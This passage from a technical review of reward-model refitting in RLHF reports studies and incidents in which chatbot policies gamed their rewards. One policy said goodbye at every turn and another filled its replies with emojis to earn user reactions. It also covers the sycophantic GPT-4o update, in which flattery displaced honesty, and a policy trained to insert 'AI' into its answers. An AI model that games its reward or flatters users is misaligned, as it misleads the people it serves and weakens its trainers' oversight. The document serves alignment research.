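| 29 December 2024 | 64.4 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 66.9 |

Less than a month after its last refit, the September reward model did no better than chance on new pairs. The October reward model ranked 64.4% of those pairs correctly, so they could be judged. On recorded conversations the September model lost even more accuracy, falling from 72.5% to between 56% and 58%, though it stayed above chance. Adding new batches did not reduce accuracy on the old ones, which Nie and colleagues attribute to keeping the annotators' instructions consistent. The product gained new features over those months while the policy was also changing, so the table shows how quickly a reward model went out of date in practice, but not how much of the decline the new policies caused.

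Regularly refitting the reward model did not prevent overoptimisation within a single round. Meta tracked how often its reward models rated a new version's responses above the previous version's. For the twelfth version, this share rose to 70.7% on users' conversations, above the 50% to 65% for successful versions, but fell to 43.7% on internal conversations. When Meta tested the version on users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The responses had also become full of emojis.

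Meta changed its annotation guidelines and data, and now aims for a share of about 60%, with 65% as the limit. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. However, the evidence for the limit is one clear failure. Engagement is also Meta's commercial aim, and a rise in it does not establish that the conversations were good for users.

In one experiment, training on prompts from conversations with the latest model instead of earlier ones raised engagement per active user by 10.6%. In another, the researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Refitting the reward model cannot correct this kind of copying, so Meta also cleans the prompts.

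### Why user ratings are biased labels

Disagreement between trained annotators did little harm to Meta's reward models. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, then tested reward models on the pairs where all three agreed. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair ranked 71.0% of these correctly, and one trained only on unanimous pairs ranked 70.9% correctly. A model without this training ranked 66.8% correctly. When annotators' differences vary from pair to pair, they can largely average out.

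Ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, are cheaper and far more plentiful, but their errors do not average out in the same way. Whether someone clicks depends on the user, the topic and the point in the conversation, as well as the quality of the response.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta fitted a reward model to the "love" reactions that users gave to about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, keeping their weights fixed at 0.7 and 0.3 while trying three weights for love. They then tested the policies on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

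| Weight on love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | up 9.7% | down 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | up 28% | down 16% | 2.8% |

The policy trained with the highest weight on love reactions sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to users who had shown no sign of leaving. People tend to leave a heart when they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one, a correlation the policy learned to exploit. Both policies trained on love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

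The reward model predicted love reactions well, but a love reaction measures something other than the quality of a response. Across ten earlier chat models, which Meta had not trained to earn love reactions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the reactions users gave. It also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a refusal a love reaction.

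Nie and colleagues found similar patterns in thumbs-up data. Users often leave a useful clarifying question unrated and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the reward model scores long answers above questions. They also tend to rate at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Some topics attract more positive ratings than others, so a reward model can score well by recognising the topic. After these findings and the failure of the twelfth version, Meta used predictions of user behaviour only to help choose training examples, not in the reward for reinforcement learning.

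A made-up example shows why more data does not help. Suppose a frank answer satisfies 80% of users and a flattering one satisfies 50%. If 2% of the users satisfied with the frank answer give it a thumbs-up, and 4% of those satisfied with the flattering one do, the thumbs-up rates are 1.6% and 2.0%. With 10,000 users for each answer, the difference is about twice its standard error, so chance could occasionally hide it. With a million users for each, it is about 21 times the standard error, and a reward model will almost certainly learn that the worse answer is better. Refitting on new ratings from the same users would repeat the error, as with the copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries.

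### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of honesty. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a short account on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

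OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback from users, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

According to the longer account, each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this probably amplified the shift.

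A reward can lose influence in this way even if nobody changes it. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and two new changes each add 0.6 in favour of flattery. The frank answer still leads by 0.4 with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 with both. If the two answers start out equally likely and the KL penalty has a beta of 0.2, the best policy gives the frank answer 88% of the time with one change and 27% with both. Changes that pass separate tests can therefore fail in combination. The numbers here are invented because OpenAI published neither its weights nor its scores.

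The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on a reward that also came from users' approval, because both could favour the same flattery.

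OpenAI spent two days monitoring the new version. To reduce the problem quickly, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Correcting the reward and training a new policy would have taken longer, leaving the faulty model in use in the meantime.

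OpenAI also announced changes to how it trains and releases models:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the numbers looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more, and some updates would go to volunteers first.
- Feedback would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

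The last of these may be hard to carry out. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model than reactions to single messages. Return visits may also fail to penalise flattery. In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, as reprinted in the *Khaleej Times*, four OpenAI employees say that users preferred the candidate version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

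### What outsiders could not check

Users could see that the model had become sycophantic and that the behaviour eased after the rollback. The explanation in terms of reward signals comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without each change. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so it does not show which of them were responsible. OpenAI did not say in either account what the primary reward signal was, or whether it had refitted an existing reward model or only added a new one.

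The two accounts also describe the ratings differently. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of OpenAI's training, and says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. The second calls the ratings an additional reward signal that the update introduced. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, such as to choose training examples. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) took the second account to mean that the ratings had never influenced the model in this way before, which surprised him because OpenAI had been collecting them for years. He also suspected that the memory feature had contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

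Accounts of the warnings before release also differ. OpenAI said that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees interviewed for the *New York Times* described a more specific complaint from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

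Meta's experiment with love reactions makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, since adding users' approval to the reward changed the chatbot's tone and lowered its helpfulness score. But the experiment used a different model and a different kind of rating, and the exploit that Han and colleagues documented was saying goodbye, not agreeing with users. The experiment therefore cannot establish how much the thumbs-up data contributed to GPT-4o's behaviour.

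## Four rounds of refitting: which data, reward model and starting policy to carry over

Anthropic and Meta changed their data, reward models and policies together from round to round, so we can't tell from their results which change had which effect. Wolf and colleagues varied them one at a time. They used small models and a simulated judge, which made it practical to run the whole loop many times.

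### The experiment

The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for methods that learn from human feedback. It has 52,000 instructions: 10,000 for teaching the starting policy to follow instructions, 20,000 for gathering comparisons, 20,000 for training the policy against the reward model and 2,000 for testing. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and the judge was a gold reward model with 7 billion. Most of the training settings came from the single-round experiments of Coste and colleagues. Each round ran as follows:

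1. The current policy writes pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward model picks the better one in each pair.
2. A reward model trains on the comparisons for five passes.
3. The policy trains against that reward model, now frozen, for 6,000 steps of PPO.
4. Every 300 steps, the researchers record the learned and gold rewards of its responses to the test instructions.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, with eight random seeds in most settings. Between rounds, they varied the three choices introduced earlier: whether to refit on the newest comparisons, all of them or a constant-size sample drawn equally from every round; how to combine the reward models; and whether the policy restarts, continues or interpolates. To combine the reward models, they tried the mean score, the lowest score and a single network with the models' averaged weights.

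### What four rounds achieved

In the first round, the gold reward rose, then collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its start, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, all three ways of handling the data kept the gold reward above zero when the policy was far from its start. When the refit used all comparisons and the policy restarted from the original each time, the gap between learned and gold reward narrowed with every round. The gains flattened after three rounds, although some gap remained.

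Gao and colleagues predicted diminishing returns. Their formula for k rounds adds b × d × log k to the true reward, so the second round contributes 0.69 times b × d, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. But the formula assumes that each round continues from the last policy and covers only part of the total distance. In the most successful runs here, each round restarted from the initial policy and covered the whole distance again. The formula also holds a and b constant, but combining the data gives each refit more labels, which can improve both. A simpler explanation for the flattening is that each refit left fewer errors for the next to correct.

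The rounds are not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if refitting it to the behaviour of the policy trained on it returns the same reward model. A theorem from the study of performative prediction, which deals with predictions that change what they predict, guarantees rapid convergence to a stable reward model under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's behaviour. Policy training often breaks this condition. In the worked example at the start, with beta = 0.2, increasing C's learned reward from half a point to a full point above A's raises the ratio of C to A in the policy's behaviour from about 0.25 to 3. With beta = 1, the same change raises the ratio only from 0.03 to 0.05, so a stronger KL penalty makes the loop steadier.

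### Fresh labels and more labels

All three data options require labelling 1,000 instructions per round, but they differ in how many of those labels the refit uses. The table shows the fourth refit, counting one comparison per instruction.

| Data for the fourth refit | Comparisons from the newest policy | Comparisons from earlier policies | Gold reward of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
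| Newest only | 1,000 | 0 | no collapse |
| Constant-size sample | 250 | 750 | no collapse, slightly higher |
| All so far | 1,000 | 3,000 | no collapse, highest between 50 and 200 nats |

The first reward model also trained on 1,000 comparisons, all from the original policy, and the policy trained on it collapsed. The newest-only model in round four had no more data than that, so the protection against collapse must come from which responses the judge labelled. The sample did slightly better with the same number of comparisons, even though only a quarter of them came from the newest policy, so old comparisons are still useful. Using all the data brought a further gain, which came from the larger number of labels.

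The experiment lacks a control in which the reward model is fitted to 4,000 comparisons from the original policy alone. The scaling law of Aouad and colleagues suggests that the extra comparisons would help little, because √(log M) is only 10% higher for 4,000 comparisons than for 1,000. But that law does not cover the fall after the peak. More labels may also have helped more than usual in this experiment, because 1,000 is below the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance.

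Wolf and colleagues see a drawback in fitting to all the data, which takes more computation each round. Over four rounds, the reward models train on 10,000 comparisons instead of 4,000. However, the old labels are already paid for, so discarding them saves only computation. The researchers also tried a way to improve the sample that takes less computation. Because the same prompt can appear in several rounds' data, they drew a sample in which each prompt occurred exactly once. It did slightly better between 100 and 250 nats.

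Theoretical work also usually assumes that the old comparisons are kept. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) defines each round's data as the previous data plus the new comparisons. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) offers some further support for mixing old and new data. Its reward model trains on preference data from the first round and comparisons between successive versions of the policy. Policies trained with the mixture did better than those trained with either kind of data alone. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead refits the reward model without collecting any new labels.

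### Reward models from earlier rounds

Designers can keep the old reward models instead of the comparisons used to fit them. The worked example shows why this might help. The true rewards of A, B and C were 5, 3 and 0, and the first reward model wrongly scored C as 6. Suppose the second reward model trains only on the newest comparisons, which pit A against C. It scores A and C correctly but has no data on B, and happens to score B as 6. The table gives the mean true reward of the best policy for each way of combining the two models, starting from the original policy with beta = 0.2.

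| Reward used | A | B | C | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1.26 |
| Second reward model | 5 | 6 | 0 | 3.01 |
| Mean of the two | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.85 |
| Lower of the two | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5.00 |
| One model fitted to both sets of comparisons | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5.00 |

When trained on the second reward model alone, the policy switches from one overrated behaviour to another. Using either the mean or the lower of the two models' scores prevents this, because each model is right where the other is wrong. Using the lower score also requires the models to share a common zero, as they do in this example.

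Averaging weights produces a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one reward model. The method comes from *WARM* (Rame, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), which averaged several reward models fine-tuned for the same task. Wolf and colleagues applied it to models from different rounds, whose training data differed much more.

In practice, combining the smaller reward models helped less than the example suggests. All the options performed about equally up to 50 nats. The mean score was not significantly better than the newest reward model alone, and averaging the weights made a difference only at moderate distances. None of the options matched a single model fitted to all the comparisons. A likely reason is that a reward model with 70 million parameters, fitted to 1,000 comparisons, also makes mistakes on familiar responses, so including an old model adds new errors as well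 as useful corrections.

The results with 160 million parameters are consistent with this. The larger reward models did better throughout, and the methods that take the mean or the lowest score across several reward models improved the most. By the fourth round, both nearly matched combining all the data. However, they still require running several reward models on every response during policy training, whereas fitting one model to all the comparisons adds work only at the refit.

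### Restarting, continuing or interpolating

To compare starting policies, Wolf and colleagues fitted the reward models to constant-size samples from all rounds. Policies that restarted from the original policy improved with each round, but those that continued from the last round overoptimised again in the second. Their mean gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward models received new labels.

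Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's output is. A policy that chooses equally among 100 responses has an entropy of log 100, or 4.6 nats. If it gives one response 99.9% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99, its entropy is about 0.01 nats. Long training against a reward model tends to lower a policy's entropy in this way.

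Suppose a policy uses the same exploit in 99.9% of its responses. Among 1,000 random pairs, only about two compare the exploit with anything else, so the judge can rarely mark it down. Even if the refit lowers the exploit's score, there is a 77% chance that every response in a batch of 256, the number Wolf and colleagues used, contains the exploit. Those responses all get similar rewards, and training has no better alternative to reinforce. The original policy still produces ordinary responses, so training it with a corrected reward model can reinforce them immediately.

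Interpolation is a compromise between continuing from the latest policy and restarting from the original. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for training language models. Suppose every round moves the policy's weights one step in the same direction, and interpolation keeps half of each step. The fourth round then starts three steps from the original if the policy continues, one and a half if it interpolates, and none if it restarts. In the experiment, interpolated policies improved steadily on average but did not catch up with restarted ones, and runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

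The larger reward model helped interpolation considerably. Wolf and colleagues suggest that it guided recovery better and that policies trained on it overoptimised less, so each round passed on a better starting policy. They think interpolation might eventually match or overtake restarting, but four rounds were too few to tell.

Continued training may also have failed partly because the rounds were too long. Each lasted 6,000 steps, long enough for the first policy to pass its peak and collapse. Gao and colleagues' prediction concerns rounds in which the policy moves only a short distance, so this result does not refute it. A fairer test would stop each round near its peak and continue from there. Outside a simulation, designers would have to find that peak without access to the true reward, for example by asking people to compare saved versions of the policy. Wolf and colleagues recommend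 stopping early when training will not restart from the original policy.

### Comparing whole distributions of rewards

Most studies of overoptimisation compare the mean learned reward with the mean gold reward. Wolf and colleagues point out that a mean can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on the policy. So they also compared the full distributions of the two rewards, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy.

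They first rescale each set of rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that two reward models that differ only in their zero point and units count as identical. The statistic then measures the similarity of any two rewards on a scale from near 0, for values far apart, to 1, for equal values. Its square is

average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

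If the distributions match, rewards from different sets are on average as similar as rewards from the same set, and the squared discrepancy is zero. Suppose the gold reward model gives half of the responses −1 and the other half 1, while the learned reward model gives three quarters of them −0.58 and the remaining quarter 1.73. Both sets of rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the learned model scores a quarter of the responses far above the rest, and a policy will move towards those responses. With similarity defined as exp(−difference² / 2), the average similarity is 0.57 within the gold rewards, 0.65 within the learned rewards and 0.55 between the two sets. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.57 + 0.65 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12.

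In every round, the discrepancy was small while the policy's responses resembled the reward model's training data, and grew as they became less similar to it. It grew fastest in the first round. After several refits, the reward model therefore still became less reliable on responses unlike its training data, even when the mean rewards had moved closer together.

The statistic does not depend on which response received which reward. In the example, a reward model that gave −1 to the better half of the responses and 1 to the worse half would have a discrepancy of zero from the gold rewards. A low discrepancy also does not guarantee a good policy. Reward models fitted only to the newest comparisons had a consistently low discrepancy in the final round, but their policies earned less gold reward than those trained with all the data.

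### Larger models and human judges

The small scale of these experiments limits what they imply for chat assistants. For each seed and setting, four rounds took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, and scoring the results with the gold reward model took about 18 more. Wolf and colleagues tested only one increase in reward model size, and it changed how well some of the options did. The ranking could change again with reward models hundreds of times larger.

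A second limitation is that the gold reward model applied the same standard in every round, so old labels never contradicted new ones. Human labelers' standards can shift when a company rewrites its instructions or hires different workers, and refitting on all the data would then average the old and new standards. As in the single-round experiments, a narrowing gap means only closer agreement with the gold model, including its mistakes.

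Meta's work on chat characters suggests that combining data can work with human labels. Nie and colleagues tested successive reward models on comparisons from all the batches up to December 2024. As they added batches between September and December, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 74.6% on recorded conversations and from 57.3% to 65.0% on live ones. Later batches did little to improve accuracy on comparisons from earlier batches, which suggests that each batch held distinct information. Meta also fine-tuned its policies from the same Llama 3.1 70B checkpoint and carried progress forward mainly through the training data. These choices did best in the small experiment, but Meta's success with them does not show that they beat the alternatives at Meta's scale.

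Developers of other systems also restart. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer. Each round begins with supervised training from the same checkpoint, on data refreshed to target the tasks the last version failed. The stated aim is to pass on improvements through the data without inheriting drift from earlier training.

The closest thing to a replication had a less encouraging result. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) ran five rounds with a 7-billion-parameter policy, combining all comparisons and restarting each time, with GPT-4.1 ranking the responses. They had trained the starting policy to keep mentioning "AI" in its good answers but not in its bad ones. In the first round, the share of responses containing the word rose from 19% to nearly 100%, and it rose about as fast in the second and third. The increase slowed in the fourth round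 and was much smaller in the fifth, but by then response quality was also improving more slowly.

The makeup of the combined data explains why the refits took so long to have an effect.

| Round | Only the preferred response mentions "AI" | Both mention it | Neither mentions it | Only the rejected response mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 3.1% | 55.6% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 28.5% | 34.4% | 37.0% | 0.08% |
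| 3 | 22.5% | 49.7% | 27.8% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 59.4% | 22.2% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 64.5% | 18.6% | 0.04% |

The first round used 5,120 prompts and each later round added 2,560. Given these figures, both responses mentioned "AI" in about 95% of the comparisons added after the first round. Such pairs can't show whether the habit is desirable, so they diluted the evidence in its favour but added almost none against it. Similarly, when a policy always uses one exploit, its judge has no responses without the exploit to compare.

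Human judges would probably not have stopped the habit of mentioning "AI". Hahm and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to choose the best and worst of four responses from the starting policy. In 36% of cases only the best response mentioned "AI", and in 1.3% only the worst did. Pairing the new policy's responses with the original policy's would not have helped either. The original answers without the word were worse, so a judge of overall quality would still have rejected them.

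## Refitting the reward model to a changed policy without new labels

Collecting new labels in every round costs money and delays training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, proposes refitting the reward model with only the comparisons collected at the start. Their method gives more weight to pairs of responses that the new policy is likely to produce.

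### Why more labels from the first policy do not help

The policy that writes the responses determines which pairs are common in the reward model's training data. If the reward model is too simple to match the judge on every pair, reducing its errors on some pairs means making errors on others. The best fit favours accuracy on the common pairs, so it changes when the policy changes.

Suppose a policy gives short, medium or long answers, and the judge always prefers medium to long and long to short. The reward model can only score an answer as a slope times its length, counted as 1, 2 or 3. The starting policy's answers are 45% short, 45% medium and 10% long. A later policy's answers are 10% short, 45% medium and 45% long.

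| Pair | Judge prefers | Share of pairs, starting policy | Share of pairs, later policy | Later share / starting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | Medium | 40.5% | 9% | 0.22 |
| Medium and long | Medium | 9% | 40.5% | 4.5 |
| Short and long | Long | 9% | 9% | 1 |

In the remaining pairs, both answers have the same length, so they get the same score whatever the slope. On the starting policy's comparisons, the slope with the lowest loss is 1.60, so longer answers score higher. Training the starting policy on this reward with a beta of about 1.07 produces the later policy in the table. On the later policy's comparisons, the best slope is −0.32. A million more comparisons from the starting policy would still give a slope of about 1.60, and further training with that slope would make long answers even more common.

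A reward model that could score medium answers highest would fit both policies equally well. The problem therefore arises only when the policy changes and the reward model cannot represent the judge exactly. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama assume that human judgement is generally too complex for the reward model to match.

### The importance weight

Statisticians correct for this kind of mismatch with importance weighting. The average loss on the new policy's comparisons is a sum over all possible comparisons:

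sum of (new probability of the comparison × loss) = sum of (old probability × (new probability / old probability) × loss)

The right-hand side is an average over the old comparisons, with each loss multiplied by a ratio. The probability of a comparison is the probability of the prompt, times the policy's probability of writing each of the two responses, times the probability of the judge's choice. The prompts and the judge stay the same, so those terms cancel:

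weight = (new probability of first response / old probability of first response) × (new probability of second response / old probability of second response)

In the example, medium answers are as common as before and long ones are 4.5 times as common, so a comparison between them gets a weight of 4.5. This raises the share of these comparisons from 9% to 9% × 4.5 = 40.5%, which matches their share under the later policy. Refitting on the weighted comparisons gives the slope of −0.32 without any new labels. That slope wrongly ranks short answers above medium ones, but such pairs have become rare. If the policy moves back towards short answers, the weights and the slope have to change again.

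An earlier method, weighted preference optimisation, uses only the new policy's probabilities as weights. These weights are correct only if the starting policy made all responses equally likely, which is not true of language models.

The full procedure is as follows:

1. The starting policy writes pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and the first reward model trains on the labels.
2. The policy generates 100,000 responses and trains on their learned rewards, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy.
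3. The system computes the probability of every labelled response under the current policy and the starting policy. A new reward model trains on the old comparisons with the resulting weights.
4. The current policy becomes the new reference for the KL penalty.
5. The system resets PPO's value function, a network that predicts the reward the policy will earn, along with the optimiser's record of past gradients.
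6. The policy trains on another 100,000 responses, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

The penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. After the refit, that should be near the current policy, so the reference policy moves there. The value function has to start over because it learned to predict the old reward. In theory, the reward model needs a refit after every policy update, but that would take far too much computation.

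The researchers first tested the procedure on a toy problem where each action was a point on a plane and the reward was a bumpy surface. The reward model had a single hidden layer of four units, so it could match the surface only locally. The true reward rose and then fell when the reward model stayed fixed, but with a weighted refit after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages.

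### How much of the correction is left

The toy problem used the full weights, which are impractical for language models because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens. If a new policy makes each of 50 tokens 10% more likely, the response becomes 117 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of almost 14,000. A few comparisons would then determine the fit. The paper's bound on the reward model's excess loss is proportional to the largest weight and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight doubles, it therefore takes about four times as many comparisons to keep the bound the same.

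To reduce this variance, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama raised each weight to a small power, 0.001. If one response has become 4 times as likely and the other twice as likely, the weight is 8, which this power reduces to 1.002. The weight of 14,000 shrinks to 1.01. In the example of answer lengths, these flattened weights move the slope only from 1.602 to 1.600, while the correct value is −0.32.

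The main experiments also replaced the old probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% new. This caps the ratio at 10, so the largest possible weight after flattening is 1.0023. A comparison that has become less likely can still lose weight, but it would have to become about 10^301 times less likely for its weight to halve. The refit was therefore close to ordinary training on the same data.

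The researchers suggest that, with responses of 106 tokens, the exponent of 0.001 roughly turns a response's ratio into an average ratio per token. An exact average would need an exponent of 1/106, or 0.009, so their setting is gentler still. They tested several exponents on summarisation, with one refit:

| Exponent | Share of new policy in the mixture | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 74.4% |
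| 0.001 | none | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | none | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | none | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | none | 72.2% |
| No refit (ordinary PPO) | – | 64.4% |

Every exponent did better than ordinary PPO, but the win rate shows no trend as the correction gets stronger. Each result comes from one random seed, and the differences between exponents are about as large as a change of seed alone could produce. The paper reports no run with an exponent of zero, which would refit the reward model with equal weights and move the KL reference as usual. Without that run, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of training a second reward model on the same data. A second model may make different mistakes from the first, as members of an ensemble do, so replacing the first model could remove some exploits even with equal weights.

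Full importance weights might not help a large reward model much either. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights affect deep networks early in training, but the effect fades over repeated passes if the network can classify all its training data correctly. Such a network can push every loss towards zero, whatever the weights. Penalising large network weights restored part of the effect, though *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the amount depends on settings unrelated to the importance weights. Importance weighting is therefore most useful for reward models that cannot fit all their data, or that stop training before they do.

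### Results on summaries and chat

For the language experiments, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled 278,496 pairs of responses from the starting policy, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The same model then judged how often the trained policy's responses beat the reference responses in the data.

| Policy and task | Starting policy | Ordinary training | One refit | Two refits |
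|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for ordinary training and 1.7 for two refits, so that gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The other rows have one seed each. For Pythia 1B on summaries, ordinary training used as many of the policy's own responses as the version with two refits, so longer training does not explain the difference. The gains on chat are much smaller. Ordinary training did unexpectedly badly on Pythia 2.8B, and the researchers had not tuned its KL penalty, so some of the 28-point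 gain in that row may reflect a weak baseline.

With GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold model as both labeller and judge, two refits raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a separate run on one seed, the win rate was 71.7% with two refits, 74.4% with three and 74.9% with four. Each refit took 52 minutes on eight GPUs, including 10 minutes to compute the weights, and two refits lengthened a run from about nine hours to eleven.

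### Moving the KL reference

The researchers also tested parts of the method separately, using one seed and Pythia 1B on summaries:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Reset of the value function and optimiser only | 60.0% |
| Move of the KL reference only | 67.5% |
| Full method, one refit | 68.6% |
| Full method, two refits | 71.7% |

Moving the reference while keeping the first reward model gained 7.9 points, compared with 12.1 for the full method. The refits and resets together account for the other 4.2 points, but that difference is uncertain because it comes from a single seed. With one refit, the advantage over moving the reference alone was only 1.1 points.

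The 2026 follow-up by Ackermann and colleagues strengthens the case that resetting the KL reference is the step that matters most. It reached 78.1% on the same task without refitting the reward model, compared with 73.6% for the full 2025 method. This comparison is not controlled, because the follow-up used a different learning algorithm and tuned its penalty more carefully. Lowering beta on a schedule that should in theory match the resets also helped, but less than the resets did.

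During these runs, Ackermann and colleagues had the gold model label new responses, but used the labels only to measure the fixed reward model's loss, not for training. After each reset, the policy's gradients grew and its learned reward rose quickly. Later in the same stage, the gradients shrank. The reward model's loss on the policy's responses also fell, because the policy was moving to responses on which the reward model made fewer errors. A refit also aims to make the reward model more accurate on the policy's responses, but does so by changing the reward model.

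Moving the reference may also help when the reward has no errors. Huang and colleagues proved that a policy can almost stop producing its best responses while its mean reward rises, and they show that moving the reference can prevent this. A penalty tied to the starting policy has to be weak for the policy to reach the maximum reward, but a weak penalty does little to stop good responses from disappearing early in training. If the reference moves, the penalty can be strong throughout, because each stage only has to make a small improvement. Their guarantees cover a simplified class of policies with fixed features and assume that the reward is correct. The tuning in the 2026 experiments fits this account, since the penalties tested for Pythia 1B were between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets and between 0.03 and 0.08 without them.

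*Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes long training runs for reasoning, also moves the reference to a recent version of the policy and resets the optimiser, but for a more practical reason. As the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the KL term can dominate the loss, and the updates become very small.

### How long to train between refits

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama tried refitting the reward model after every 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 responses. The longest interval gave the highest final score, and also a better score at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the reward model became less accurate with every policy update. Short intervals seemed to have an advantage only early in training, which could matter if policy training has to be short.

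Their explanation is that each refit also resets the value function. PPO reinforces a response when its reward exceeds the value function's prediction, so poor predictions lead to poor updates. The value function's error stayed high for roughly the first 20,000 responses after a reset. With refits every 10,000 responses, the policy would never train with an accurate value function, whereas with refits every 100,000 it would have one about 80% of the time.

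This can't be the whole explanation. In the 2026 follow-up, Ackermann and colleagues used an algorithm without a value function, which compares each response's reward with the average reward for the same prompt. Longer stages still generally did better, which is consistent with the reward model's loss falling late in each stage. Neither study refitted the reward model often while leaving the value function and the KL reference alone, so it is unclear whether frequent refits are themselves harmful.

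The result also seems to conflict with the four-round experiments by Wolf and colleagues, in which policies that continued from one long round to the next never recovered from overoptimisation. Their first reward model was trained on only 1,000 labelled prompts, and the policy had already collapsed by the end of the first round. The reward model here was trained on 278,496 comparisons, and the policy had levelled off but not collapsed by the end of the first stage, so the next stage started from a good policy.

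### Inventing labels for new responses

Importance weighting never shows the reward model a new response. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, add the policy's new responses to the training data and invent the labels. After one ordinary round of training, their method runs as follows:

1. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt.
2. A language model groups responses that mean the same thing.
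3. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, the one in it with the highest learned reward becomes the preferred response. A random response from another group becomes the rejected one.
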